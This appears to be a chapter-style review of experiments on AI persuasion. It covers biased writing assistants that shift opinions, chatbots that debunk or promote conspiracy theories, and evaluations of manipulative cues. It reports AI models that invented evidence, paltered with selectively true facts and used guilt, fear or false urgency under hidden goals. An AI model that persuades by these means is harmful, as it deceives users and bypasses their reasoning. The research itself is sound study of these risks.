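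*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,485 participants wrote about whether schools should use standardised tests. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant running on GPT-3.5 that offered phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing. A third group had no assistant but read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. Everyone then gave their opinion in a survey that included unrelated topics to disguise its purpose.

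The scale ran from 1 for "no" to 5 for "yes", with 3 for "not sure", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People who had the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone, or about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The assistant also had a stronger effect than the list.

The list lets a researcher tell how much of the half-point shift came from the arguments alone. If the suggestions had worked only because they contained good arguments that people had not thought of, the list should have worked as well, and it did not. This matters for endorsement too, because somebody who changed her mind on hearing a new argument has an easy reason to stand by the change.

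The comparison is imperfect because people can skim a list and see it only once, before they have begun to think, whereas an assistant's suggestions appear repeatedly and fit the sentence being written. A stricter version would pair each reader with an assistant user and show the reader the same suggestions the user had received, at similar moments but in a panel beside the text, with no way to insert them. If the assistant still had more effect, timing and relevance could no longer explain the difference.

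About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, and their attitudes also shifted. They chose not to accept, so they are not a random sample of the group. But in the earlier experiment, the people who disagreed with the assistant accepted least. If the same was true here, those who accepted nothing started out further from the AI's position than the average participant. That would make it more striking that they ended up closer to it than people who wrote alone.

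### Four more topics, a warning and a debriefing

In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task. This provided a baseline and left participants time to forget the exact number they had given. The researchers then randomly assigned each person one of four topics: the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms, or fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas. The assistant now ran on GPT-4 and leaned conservative on some topics and liberal on others.

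Again people moved towards the assistant's side, and the control group did not. No single topic had assistants on opposite sides, but the assistant took the liberal side on some topics and the conservative side on others, which partly makes up for this. If using an assistant made people more liberal whatever it suggested, they would have moved away from the conservative suggestions. Roughly three-quarters of the people with AI help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", as Science News reports, and most denied that it had influenced them.

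The researchers expected that telling people about the bias would reduce the shift in their attitudes. They warned some participants before the writing and debriefed others immediately after it. The debriefing presumably came before the final attitude questions, since otherwise it could not have affected the measured shift. Dolan reports that neither message reduced the shift, and quotes Williams-Ceci as "very surprised" that the warning failed.

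The content of the messages matters a great deal here, and published descriptions of it differ. Science News likens the warning to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* describes a warning about misinformation, but also quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, as saying that they told people the AI would be, or had been, biased. None of these three messages, as described, amounts to a full reveal. A notice about mistakes prompts people to check facts, but most of the suggestions may have been factually fine. Telling participants about a bias is more useful, but those who don't know its direction still have to work out which of their thoughts to distrust.

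In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, seeing the chatbot's actual instructions beforehand did halve the rise in support. The contrast with the writing assistant may come from the more explicit message or from the form of the exposure. People who have been warned about a chatbot can argue with it, but arguing with text that completes their own sentence is harder. Separating the two explanations would require giving users of a writing assistant an equally explicit message.

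Of the two messages, only the debriefing bears on endorsement, because it came after the exposure. It may have failed because people stood by the change or because they did not believe it had happened to them. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a partial effect. Suppose the 1,097 participants were divided equally between four groups: writing alone, using the assistant without any message, using it after a warning, and using it before a debriefing. If individual changes had a standard deviation of one point, the comparison between assistant users with and without the debriefing would have a margin of error of about 0.17 points. If the shift was half a point, a debriefing that removed a third of it could easily have gone unnoticed.

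### How a suggestion may change a mind

One possible explanation is that the participants persuaded themselves by putting a view into words. Psychologists have long known that people can do this, and Williams-Ceci lists several possible reasons in the interview with Dolan. People may feel uncomfortable about having written something they don't believe, and adjust the belief (cognitive dissonance). People without a firm opinion may infer one from their own behaviour, concluding that they must like the charge because they just defended it (self-perception). Or the writing may leave one side's arguments fresher in memory than the other's (biased scanning). The experiments do not show which of these reasons applies.

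The other possibility is that the suggestions affect which considerations Karim thinks about. The assistant could shift his opinion by making him think of quiet streets rather than the cost to commuters, even if it doesn't convince him that quiet streets are worth a toll.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied the writing process. They asked 19 people to write about social media with a biased assistant, then played each of them a recording of the session, pausing at each suggestion to ask what they had been thinking. Many had begun by searching their own experience, but once a suggestion appeared, they stopped searching and started judging whether they agreed with it. They accepted suggestions readily. One participant had meant to write mostly about the good side of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another would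 not have thought of misinformation or hate speech without the assistant. Writers then reworded what they had accepted and added stories from their own lives, so that by the end the idea felt like theirs. People who rejected a suggestion often wrote about its subject anyway, because they argued with it in their text.

The researchers also analyzed the logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text that its users produced. Across all topics, the odds that a post mentioned a topic were about four times as high if the writer had seen at least one suggestion on it. Counting only the words writers typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high.

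These figures partly reflect the participants' influence on the assistant. It continued whatever a participant had begun, so someone already writing about addiction would get suggestions about addiction. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work is not strictly causal. However, the random assignment does show that the critical assistant led people to write more about harms, because the two assisted groups differed only by chance at the start.

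Both explanations have support, and they are compatible. Agenda-setting easily explains why people who accepted no suggestions still shifted. But this does not rule out self-persuasion, because those people still wrote an essay, and if the suggestions influenced what they wrote, their own sentences may have persuaded them. Jakesch and colleagues found that the assistants affected posts from the first sentence, with no gradual build-up, which fits a change in what comes to mind better than gradual persuasion by a series of arguments. The list's weaker effect suggests instead that something about writing matters, though a list is also easier to forget.

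To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could ask participants after the survey to name every consideration that occurs to them, then show half the participants the considerations that the assistant had left out. If the shift came from a one-sided set of considerations, seeing the missing ones should shrink it. If people had talked themselves into a new view, they would be more likely to keep it and to find answers to the missing points. The result would also help researchers design a reveal. Karim may need to know which considerations his software left out, as well as that it was biased, before he can judge his new opinion.

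### What people write and what they think

The opinions people express with AI help can differ widely from the attitudes they hold without anyone objecting. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 1,501 British adults rate their agreement with political proposals, give their reasons and write a paragraph on each. One of three AI models then produced its own version of the paragraph, which the writers had to edit until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time. They preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases, and about half of those times they said this was because it expressed their opinion better.

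Readers who did not know which text was which rated the writers of the AI versions 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, and much more confident. Most writers disliked the idea of an AI making their political views seem more extreme. In a test of pop-up notices with another 669 writers, those told that AI tends to do this edited no more than the others and preferred the AI text just as often.

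The writers had recorded their own positions before the AI wrote anything, so this finding concerns how their views came across. A researcher who treated the paragraphs as measures of attitude would conclude that AI had made Britons more extreme, when it may only have made them sound more extreme. A writer's approval of the text is also weak evidence that she endorses a change in her attitude, because she can accept a paragraph as a fair statement of her opinion, or as good enough to send, without her opinion having changed.

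Independent judges are nevertheless worth the expense. They show whether the exposure affected what people wrote, which matters most when the survey finds no change in attitudes. If neither the text nor the attitudes changed, the suggestions were probably too weak or too easy to ignore. If only the text changed, people wrote one thing and went on thinking another. The result also depends on how much text the judges assess at once. Jakesch and colleagues' judges labelled single sentences, so a post with three complaints and a conclusion that social media is good on balance would count as mostly critical. Röttger and colleagues' readers rated whole paragraphs, with about ten readers for each, which captures the overall impression but cannot show where in the text the AI's influence lies.

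The survey is also an imperfect measure of private opinion. A participant who has just written five sentences defending the congestion charge may tick "yes" to be consistent. Putting unrelated questions between the essay and the survey helps a little. Asking her again on another day helps more, as does having her write about the charge a second time with the assistant switched off. If she still raises the same one-sided considerations, the assistant's influence has persisted after she stopped using it.

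The usual measures don't cover what people think of the change itself, but one participant interviewed by Bhat and colleagues volunteered an opinion. While watching the replay, this writer noticed that they had drifted from an originally neutral stance and was "fine with it", because it would always have been possible to take the words back. The researchers didn't explain that the assistant was biased until after the interview, so the writer approved of the change without knowing that somebody had built the software to produce it.

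## Exposing people to persuasive dialogue about conspiracy theories

A biased writing assistant can shift opinions without arguing with the writer, whereas a chatbot can argue openly and at length. Some of the best-known experiments on open persuasion by chatbots concern conspiracy theories, which explain important events as secret plots by powerful people. Conspiracy theories are useful to study because researchers can tell whether a change in belief is a move towards the truth, as it is when somebody stops believing that NASA staged the moon landings. Nobody can look up whether Karim gets closer to the right answer when he moves from 40 to 55 on the congestion charge.

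Belief in a conspiracy theory concerns what happened, not whether something is good or bad, so strictly speaking it is not an attitude. But researchers measure it in much the same way and can define the shift as before.

### Three rounds of rebuttal

Most of this research builds on an experiment that Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (*Science*, 2024). The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found credible and then the evidence that had first convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed these answers into one sentence. Participants rated their confidence that the sentence was true from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true).

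This lets participants rate their own beliefs on a common scale. It also suits a persuasive dialogue, because two people can believe the same theory for different reasons, and a leaflet that rebuts one person's evidence may not address the other's. If the model summarizes a belief badly, however, the participant will rate a claim they never made. Costello and colleagues therefore asked participants whether the summary was accurate and excluded those who said it was not. They also excluded people who had not described a genuine conspiracy theory and people whose first rating was below 50.

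Participants were then randomly assigned, 60% to a debunking conversation and 40% to a control group. In the debunking conversation, the model received the participant's theory, reasons and rating, with instructions to argue the participant out of the theory. Participants knew that they were talking to an AI, but not that it would try to change their minds. The conversation had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average, and the model's replies were often hundreds of words long. The control group talked to the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or cats and dogs. Everyone then rated the same sentence again.

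The control group matters more than usual here because the researchers selected people for their high ratings. Someone whose confidence varies around 50 gets into the study only if she rates her belief on a confident day, and her next rating will tend to be lower even if nobody argues with her. This is regression to the mean, and it affects both groups alike. In the first of the study's two experiments, participants also rated 15 well-known theories before and after the conversation. According to the original article, ratings of the theories that people had believed at the start fell by 9.4 points after a debunking conversation and by 3.3 points after a control chat. The 3.3-point drop gives an idea of the size of regression to the mean, and without a control group, the researchers would have attributed it to the AI.

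The debunking conversations reduced participants' belief in their chosen theory by about 20%, while belief in the control group barely changed. The researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again after 10 days and two months, and found no detectable return towards the old belief. About 14% did not complete the follow-up, but most of the effect remained even assuming that all of them had fully reverted.

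The conversations also affected beliefs that nobody had discussed. Across the 15 well-known theories, including those that participants had never believed, average belief fell by about 3 points in the debunking group. In the second experiment, participants became more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory and to argue with people who believed it. These side effects complicate a study of endorsement, because participants may not notice them. A woman may be glad to have stopped believing that the moon landings were faked, but not realize that she now doubts other theories more too. If the reveal mentions only the moon landings, she has no chance to object to the other changes.

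### The correction of 2026

In 2026, *Science* attached an expression of concern to the article, a notice that alerts readers to possible problems while a journal investigates. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, inconsistencies in the reporting and problems with the public dataset made some published values hard to reproduce. Costello and colleagues traced these problems to a published analysis that had not screened participants as the article described, and to an error in merging code that had added extra rows to the dataset.

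Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data on 29 September 2026, in an archive titled *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The first experiment now has 748 screened participants and the second has 1,346. Of these 2,094 people, 2,044 gave both ratings. The original abstract reported 2,190 believers. The corrected abstract still reports that conspiracy belief fell by about 20%, that the drop remained two months later, and that belief in unrelated theories also weakened.

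The screening mistake did less damage than it could have because the rules about people's beliefs used answers they gave before the conversation. Misapplying such a rule changes which people the result describes, but it does not favour one group over the other. A rule based on answers from after the conversation could have removed people the AI had failed to persuade.

Other researchers have since found the same effect. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced it in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). A team from Radboud University and the University of Erfurt also reproduced it for theories about COVID-19. The original figures may be slightly off, but there is little reason left to doubt that these conversations reduce belief.

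### Taking the conversation apart

It matters whether a chatbot changed someone's mind with a good argument or with its pleasant manner, because people can more easily endorse a change that came from the argument.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) randomly assigned 1,290 believers in conspiracy theories to either the standard version of the experiment or one of seven versions that each changed a single feature.

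| Version | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard debunking conversation | 10.9 |
| The model informs without trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| The model's replies are about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants expect a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants know that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The rated sentence leaves out the participant's own evidence | 13.3 |
| The first rating comes before participants describe their evidence | 10.3 |
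| The model persuades without facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts clearly differed from the standard one. Two of the other versions were tests of the measurement. In the 2024 study, the sentence that people rated often included their own evidence, so a lower rating might have meant only that they doubted the evidence, while still believing the theory. But belief fell at least as far when the sentence left the evidence out. It also fell about as far when people gave their first rating before describing their evidence, so having described it first does not explain the drop.

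The version without facts is harder to interpret than it looks in the table. When instructed not to use evidence, the model told stories and appealed to feelings, and in 91% of its opening messages it asked participants to think about the people affected by the events. The experiment therefore compared factual argument with a different style of persuasion. The instructions also removed facts, sources and precision together, so the results can't show which of these mattered most.

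The features in the other rows may have had some influence even though the results were similar, because each comparison was likely to detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the standard effect. This limit matters most for the participants who knew the AI's aim. The warning reduced the effect by an estimated 1.8 points. The data make it unlikely that the warning removed half of the effect, as forewarning did in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, but they can't rule out a loss of a third. Participants in that experiment also had a better reason for distrust, because their chatbot was instructed to hide its purpose.

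A second experiment with 903 believers, using the newer model GPT-5.2, tested whether conversation is necessary. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a debunking conversation, by 11.8 after a single message tailored to the participant's theory, and by 1.4 after an unrelated chat. The single message had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect (uncertainty range 58% to 101%). This format is attractive for experiments because each participant gets one text and cannot steer the model with replies.

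About 5% of the people in the debunking conversation left before the final rating, compared with fewer than 1% of those who got the single message. If the AI had annoyed the people who left, the ratings of those who stayed would overstate how persuasive it was. The researchers therefore counted everyone who left as unchanged, using their first rating as their last. The conversation still had an effect of 12.5 points compared with the control chat. Leaving partway through might itself be a sign of rejection, so a study of endorsement could usefully ask people why they left.

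### Who people think they are talking to

*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people accept these arguments because they think of a machine as neutral. The researchers told some of the 955 participants that they were talking to an AI, and others only that they were talking to an expert. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and belief in other claims that experts reject fell by about 5, with no detectable difference between the labels. However, in their comments at the end, 21% of the expert group suspected an AI, while 45% referred to a human and the rest wrote too little to tell.

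The Radboud and Erfurt team (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) got a different result in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. They recruited British and American adults with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine, who debated a conspiracy theory about the pandemic with Claude Sonnet 4. One group knew they were talking to an AI. Another group believed they were talking to a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker, and the researchers added delays and spelling mistakes to make this believable. Belief in the theory fell by 7 points in the group that knew it was an AI and by 13 points in the group that thought it was a person, while it rose by about 1 point in a control group.

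That gap is less certain than it looks, because the researchers removed 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, and only the group with the human label could contain such people. Dropping participants who do not believe a reveal creates the same problem. The 87 resembled the others in age, education and initial belief, but people who see through a deception may also be harder to persuade. About 180 people with the human label remained in the analysis. If the 87 had stayed in and none of them had changed their minds, the average fall in their group would have been about 9 points, close to the 7 points with the AI label. That assumption is deliberately harsh, so the true gap is probably between this one and the reported one.

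Persuasion may depend more on whose side people think the AI is on than on whether it is an AI. In *Just the Facts*, the effect was larger among people who trusted AI more, although it was still substantial among those who trusted it little. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that when researchers led people to see a model as politically biased, they rated it as less persuasive and were less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again. A reveal can similarly reduce people's trust in an AI.

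### Arguing for and against the same theories

The experiments so far all pushed people towards the truth. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans across four experiments to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person to a model that argued either for or against it.

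Only people whose first rating was between 25 and 75 took part, so everyone had room to move in either direction. If the researchers had argued against the conspiracy theory with believers and for it with sceptics, any difference in the results might have been due to the people rather than the arguments.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, and its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against. The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o, which misled people just as readily, and belief rose by 11.9 points or fell by 12.9. The difference in size between the two effects was not statistically significant in either experiment. One participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49 to 99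 during a conversation in which the model agreed with the claim and made up evidence for it.

None of the experiments had a group that received no persuasion, so random assignment establishes only the gap between the groups, as with two opposed writing assistants. In the first experiment, that gap was nearly 26 points. Ratings moved very little in earlier control groups, so it is reasonable to divide the gap into a rise in one group and a fall in the other. Dividing it this way would be much riskier for a topic in the news, such as a congestion charge in the month before a vote.

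Although the average changes were equal, 16% of the people who heard the case against the theory in the first experiment moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The misleading model led many people to think there might be some truth in the theory, while the other model persuaded a smaller number to abandon it almost entirely. Arguing for the truth may therefore be more likely to produce large changes, but the researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the data.

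Trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people who heard the model argue for the conspiracy theory, and by 0.37 points among people who heard it argue against the theory. The misled group also rated the AI's arguments as stronger, more informative and less adversarial. This may be because participants had chosen theories that they half believed, so the misleading model was partly agreeing with them. The gap in trust is small, and when all four experiments are pooled, the model that argued against the theory received slightly higher ratings. But there is no sign that people sensed something was wrong and trusted the AI less.

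### Telling the model to be truthful

The third experiment repeated the second with an added instruction for the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing against the theory lowered belief by 11.0 points, about as much as before. Arguing for it raised belief by only 4.6 points, roughly two-thirds less than in the second experiment.

Part of this reduction arose because the model did not try to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts, and belief fell by 14 points. In the rest, the effect was still only 64% as large as it was without the instruction. An automated fact-check found that the share of false claims in the case for the theory had dropped from 23% to 6%.

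The chatbot could therefore still move people a fair amount towards false beliefs with mostly true statements. The researchers call this paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression, for example by leaving out context. The ordinary GPT-4o did it too, and in the most accurate quarter of its conversations, arguing for the theory still raised belief by 11.5 points, almost as much as the average. An experimenter who counts only false statements would judge many of these conversations harmless. Karim's chatbot also used real traffic figures and left out the unfavourable ones.

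The fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, compared four of the leading models of the time, again allowing them to invent evidence. When instructed to promote the theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by between 16 and 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite the same instructions, so belief fell by 14 points. Because a model may not follow its randomly assigned instructions, researchers have to read or classify the conversations before they describe what participants were exposed to.

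Participants also wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. The share of people who would publicly support the theory fell by 24 percentage points among those who heard the case against it, but rose by at most 9 points among those who heard the case for it, even with models that had greatly increased belief. The misled participants' opinions moved further than what they were willing to say in public, whereas with the biased writing assistants, the text had moved further than the opinions. The misled participants may have held the new belief less firmly than their ratings suggest, or held it firmly but been afraid of looking foolish.

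### Undoing the damage

Everyone who heard the case for a theory received a correction before leaving the study. They first read that the AI might have used false information and confirmed that they understood this. They then had a second conversation with a fresh copy of a model, which had the full transcript and the original instructions and rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. The participant whose belief had gone from 49 to 99 finished at 10.

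Such a correction combines a reveal with new persuasion, so the drop in belief does not measure how much of the shift people withdrew because of the reveal. Belief probably ended below its starting point because the second conversation also debunked the theory. In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave the same kind of second conversation to people who had heard the case against the theory. The second conversation reversed the effect of the misleading conversations but not the effect of the debunking ones.

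### Size and persistence prove nothing about quality

Suppose a company announces that its chatbot changed people's belief in a claim by 12 points and that the change lasted two months. The size of the change would not help anyone decide whether the chatbot had informed people or lied to them, because GPT-4o changed belief by about 12 points in each direction. Before the experiments in both directions, the company's result might have seemed like evidence that its chatbot had good arguments.

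Nobody has measured persistence in both directions. The two-month figure comes from debunking, and the researchers rightly corrected the misled participants straight away. False beliefs from a chatbot may fade faster. But the conspiracy theories that people brought to the 2024 study had persisted despite being false, so it would be unwise to treat durability as a sign that a change in belief is a good one.

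The two kinds of conversation differ in how the model persuaded people. The truth constraint is good evidence for this, because it changed the model's methods without changing its goal, and only the misleading effect shrank, not the debunking effect. A researcher who wants to defend a persuasive chatbot therefore needs evidence about what it told people and what it left out.

### Whether accurate debunking is endorsed

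Participants in these studies were not asked whether, knowing how their belief had changed, they accepted the change. There is some reason to think they would have. For the 2024 study, a professional fact-checker examined 128 claims from example conversations and rated 127 true and one misleading. Most of the effect disappeared when the model could not use facts and arguments. People seem to have changed their minds largely because they had learned something, as Ruth did.

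The best evidence comes from the participants in *Just the Facts* who knew before the conversation that the AI would try to talk them out of their theory. They still rated the theory 9 points lower afterwards. Unlike Karim, they knew the AI's aim when they chose that final rating. However, nobody showed them how much their rating had changed or asked what they thought of the change.

The other participants' comments are weaker evidence. Costello and colleagues asked those whose belief had fallen what they had found persuasive, and the great majority mentioned facts, evidence or logic. The question presupposed that something was persuasive, so it invited reasons rather than objections. Even so, 15% of these people criticized the AI. Criticism was much more common among people whose belief had fallen by 20 points or less than among those whose belief had fallen further. Some people with small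 changes may have lowered their belief while still having reservations, and it would be most useful to ask these participants whether they endorse the change.

A more basic problem with favourable comments is that people may also approve of arguments that deceive them. In the first two experiments of the study where the AI argued both for and against conspiracy theories, people it had deceived gave its arguments higher ratings for strength than people it had informed did. If approval given before people learned of the deception counted as endorsement, deception would have scored higher than debunking.

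Debunking may also be a misleadingly easy case because, with a factual belief, accepting the evidence comes close to accepting the change. Someone who accepts that the moon landings took place can hardly want to go on believing that they didn't. But Karim could accept every figure that the chatbot gave him about the congestion charge and still object that it had got him to care more about quiet streets than about his neighbour's commute. Even a factual belief can matter to someone for reasons other than its truth. In *Just the Facts*, people who called their theory very important to their worldview still lowered their ratings by 8 points on average in the versions that used evidence. A man who met most of his friends through such a theory might concede that the evidence is against it and still wish that he had never opened the chat.

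Most people would therefore probably endorse being persuaded by accurate debunking, but this prediction should be tested. The two-direction design can also test the measure of endorsement, because it produces one group that the AI has informed and another that it has misled, with similar changes in belief. If both groups get the same endorsement score after they have learned the truth, the measure probably reflects politeness or annoyance with the study.

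Neither side of the congestion charge debate is the true one, so researchers would need to vary the chatbot's honesty separately from the side it argues. They could use four chatbots, with one fair and one misleading chatbot on each side. Afterward, they would tell each participant truthfully what her chatbot had done, without adding any new arguments about the charge. If people reversed more of their attitude change after a misleading case than after a fair one, both when the chatbot argued for the charge and when it argued against it, the measure would be responding to how the AI had treated them rather than which side they had ended up on.

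## Checking by what means the AI persuaded

A researcher can also judge an influence without asking the person it changed, so the judgement doesn't depend on that person's mood, memory or wish to please. The log of Karim's chat contains everything the AI wrote, and the researchers know what instructions they gave it. Anyone who compares the log with a list of the main findings on congestion charges can see that the AI left out the unfavourable ones.

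This approach relies on distinguishing persuasion from manipulation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, bases the distinction on whether people get reasons they can inspect and reject.

### Process harm and outcome harm

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) turned this distinction into a test in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using the company's model Gemini 3 Pro. They define manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. In their view, it always causes process harm, even if the person's beliefs and actions don't change, but it causes outcome harm only if it works and the new belief or action is bad for the person. For example, a chatbot that invents a deadline to sell a poor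 investment does process harm to everyone who reads the message, but outcome harm only to those who buy.

Akbulut and colleagues measured the process by propensity, the share of the model's replies that contained at least one of eight manipulative cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, sowing doubt about the people and institutions around the user, sowing doubt about the user's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. They measured the outcome by efficacy, how often people changed their beliefs or acted. Honest arguments can also change beliefs, so efficacy is only a rough measure of outcome harm.

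The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. In one, the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative cues. In another, it had a hidden goal but instructions not to deceive anyone or make things up. The third group had no AI and turned over cards with arguments that favoured one side. This is a demanding comparison because the cards could also change attitudes. The difference between an AI group and the card group therefore measures only the AI's effect beyond that of the cards, not the total shift T.

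Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund, or chose between two food supplements. They gave a rating or allocation from 0 to 100 before and after. People who started on the opposite side counted as flipped if they crossed the midpoint. Those who were neutral or already agreed counted as strengthened if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. Participants could then give up part of a small bonus to support a campaign group, invest in their chosen strategy or try the supplement. The groups, funds and supplements were invented, but participants learned this only in the debriefing. The bonus choice is a useful check on the ratings, because participants could change a rating out of politeness without giving up any money.

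### More manipulation, much the same movement

From the published counts and odds ratios, one can work out what share of the people who started on the opposite side changed sides:

| | Told to manipulate | Hidden goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Finance | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health | 55% | 41% | 46% |

Akbulut and colleagues report such results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. With the hidden goal only, 232 people changed sides on policy and 276 did not, which gives odds of 0.84. With the cards, 174 changed sides and 379 did not, which gives odds of 0.46. The share who changed sides was 46% with the hidden goal only and 31% with the cards. That is a little under 50% higher, not 83% higher as someone might conclude from the odds ratio of 1.83.

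In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative cue when the model was told to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it was not. The instructions made no detectable difference to how many people changed sides. In each AI group, about 15% of participants donated.

The results in health and finance complicate this. Instructions to manipulate clearly helped in health, and in finance they strengthened existing preferences more often. But the researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so nobody knows how manipulative the health chatbot was. Participants also found the health chatbot less helpful without these instructions, so the instructions may have helped only by making it less dull. The results therefore show that cue frequency was not a consistent guide to success, but they don't show that manipulation doesn't work.

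The transcripts also have to come from real participants. When a second AI played the participant, the rates of manipulative replies rose to 64.5% and 22.3%.

### Why counting cues cannot show what worked

Akbulut and colleagues also compared conversations with and without a given cue. People were less likely to move towards the AI's position when it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it had maligned an out-group or cast doubt on their surroundings. The experiment randomly assigned the model's instructions, but the cues each person met depended partly on what that person wrote, so this comparison can't establish that appealing to fear made people less likely to move.

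Suppose a chatbot appeals to fear only when someone resists. Resistant people move by 4 points whatever it does, and open-minded people move by 12. The appeals have no effect, yet attitudes shift 8 points less in the conversations that contain them. The same problem affects any mediator, a step between the exposure and the change in attitude. Adjusting for people's initial ratings helps, but two people who both start at 40 can still differ in stubbornness.

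It is better to randomise which means of persuasion the AI may use. If chance decides whether it may appeal to fear, people who resist persuasion are equally common in both groups. The experiment then measures the effect of the instruction given to the AI, which can change other things besides its appeals to fear.

### Facts, true and false

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied 76,977 British adults and 19 models, and randomly assigned each persuasive conversation one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values or supplying facts and evidence. Telling the model to supply information worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers only told it to be as persuasive as it could. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated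 with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

Supplying evidence is the standard example of a clean means of persuasion, but when the models supplied more evidence, a larger share of it was wrong. Overall, 81% of claims were rated accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, the figure fell from 78% under the other strategies to 62% under the information strategy. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions had an effect of 15.9 points, and 30% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

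The false claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims, and no more persuasive for being false. In one group, the researchers told a model to fabricate information, and it was no more persuasive, but this is weak evidence because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). On political questions, a false claim seems to persuade about as well as a true one. This is compatible with the large effect of the truth constraint on arguments for conspiracy theories, because a false theory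 has few true facts to support it.

The same researchers also limited one AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed. It made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and its effect fell by 4.2 points. The limit changed the length, speed and content of the messages together, so this result can't show that the smaller number of claims alone caused the drop.

### Getting people to act

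Information appears to matter less for what people do. In Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (2026), AI models tried to get 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects from nuclear weapons to the treatment of pigs. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

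In the first experiment, instructions to give information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a mixture of other instructions, but the effects on signing were almost the same, at 12 and 13 points. The second experiment compared eight strategies. Information was the least effective at getting signatures (16.2 points), and a combination of all the strategies was the most effective (23.7 points). The conditions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures (the correlation was 0.05 across 15 conditions and 0.18 across eight). These are too few conditions to rule out a moderate relationship, and the 95% interval for the first correlation runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.55. More convincing evidence that the two effects are separate is that attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the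 petition, while signing increased mainly among people who had.

A study that asks participants only whether they endorse changes in their attitudes can miss actions they regret. One of the strategies led participants step by step from a shared value to a stated intention and then to a pledge. A woman who already opposed nuclear weapons might sign under that pressure without changing her attitude. She would have no attitude change to reject, although she may regret giving a campaign group her email address. Researchers should ask about the signature separately and, if possible, help her withdraw it.

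### How to code a transcript

All these figures depend on a person or model having classified the conversations correctly. Classification starts with a codebook that defines each tactic and gives a clear example and a near miss. Akbulut and colleagues define an appeal to fear as one that exaggerates a real danger or invents one. Citing the correct number of deaths from traffic fumes is therefore a near miss, and a coder needs to know that number to tell whether the AI exaggerated. Researchers should finish the codebook before they look at anyone's change in attitude, or they may define manipulation as whatever changed attitudes.

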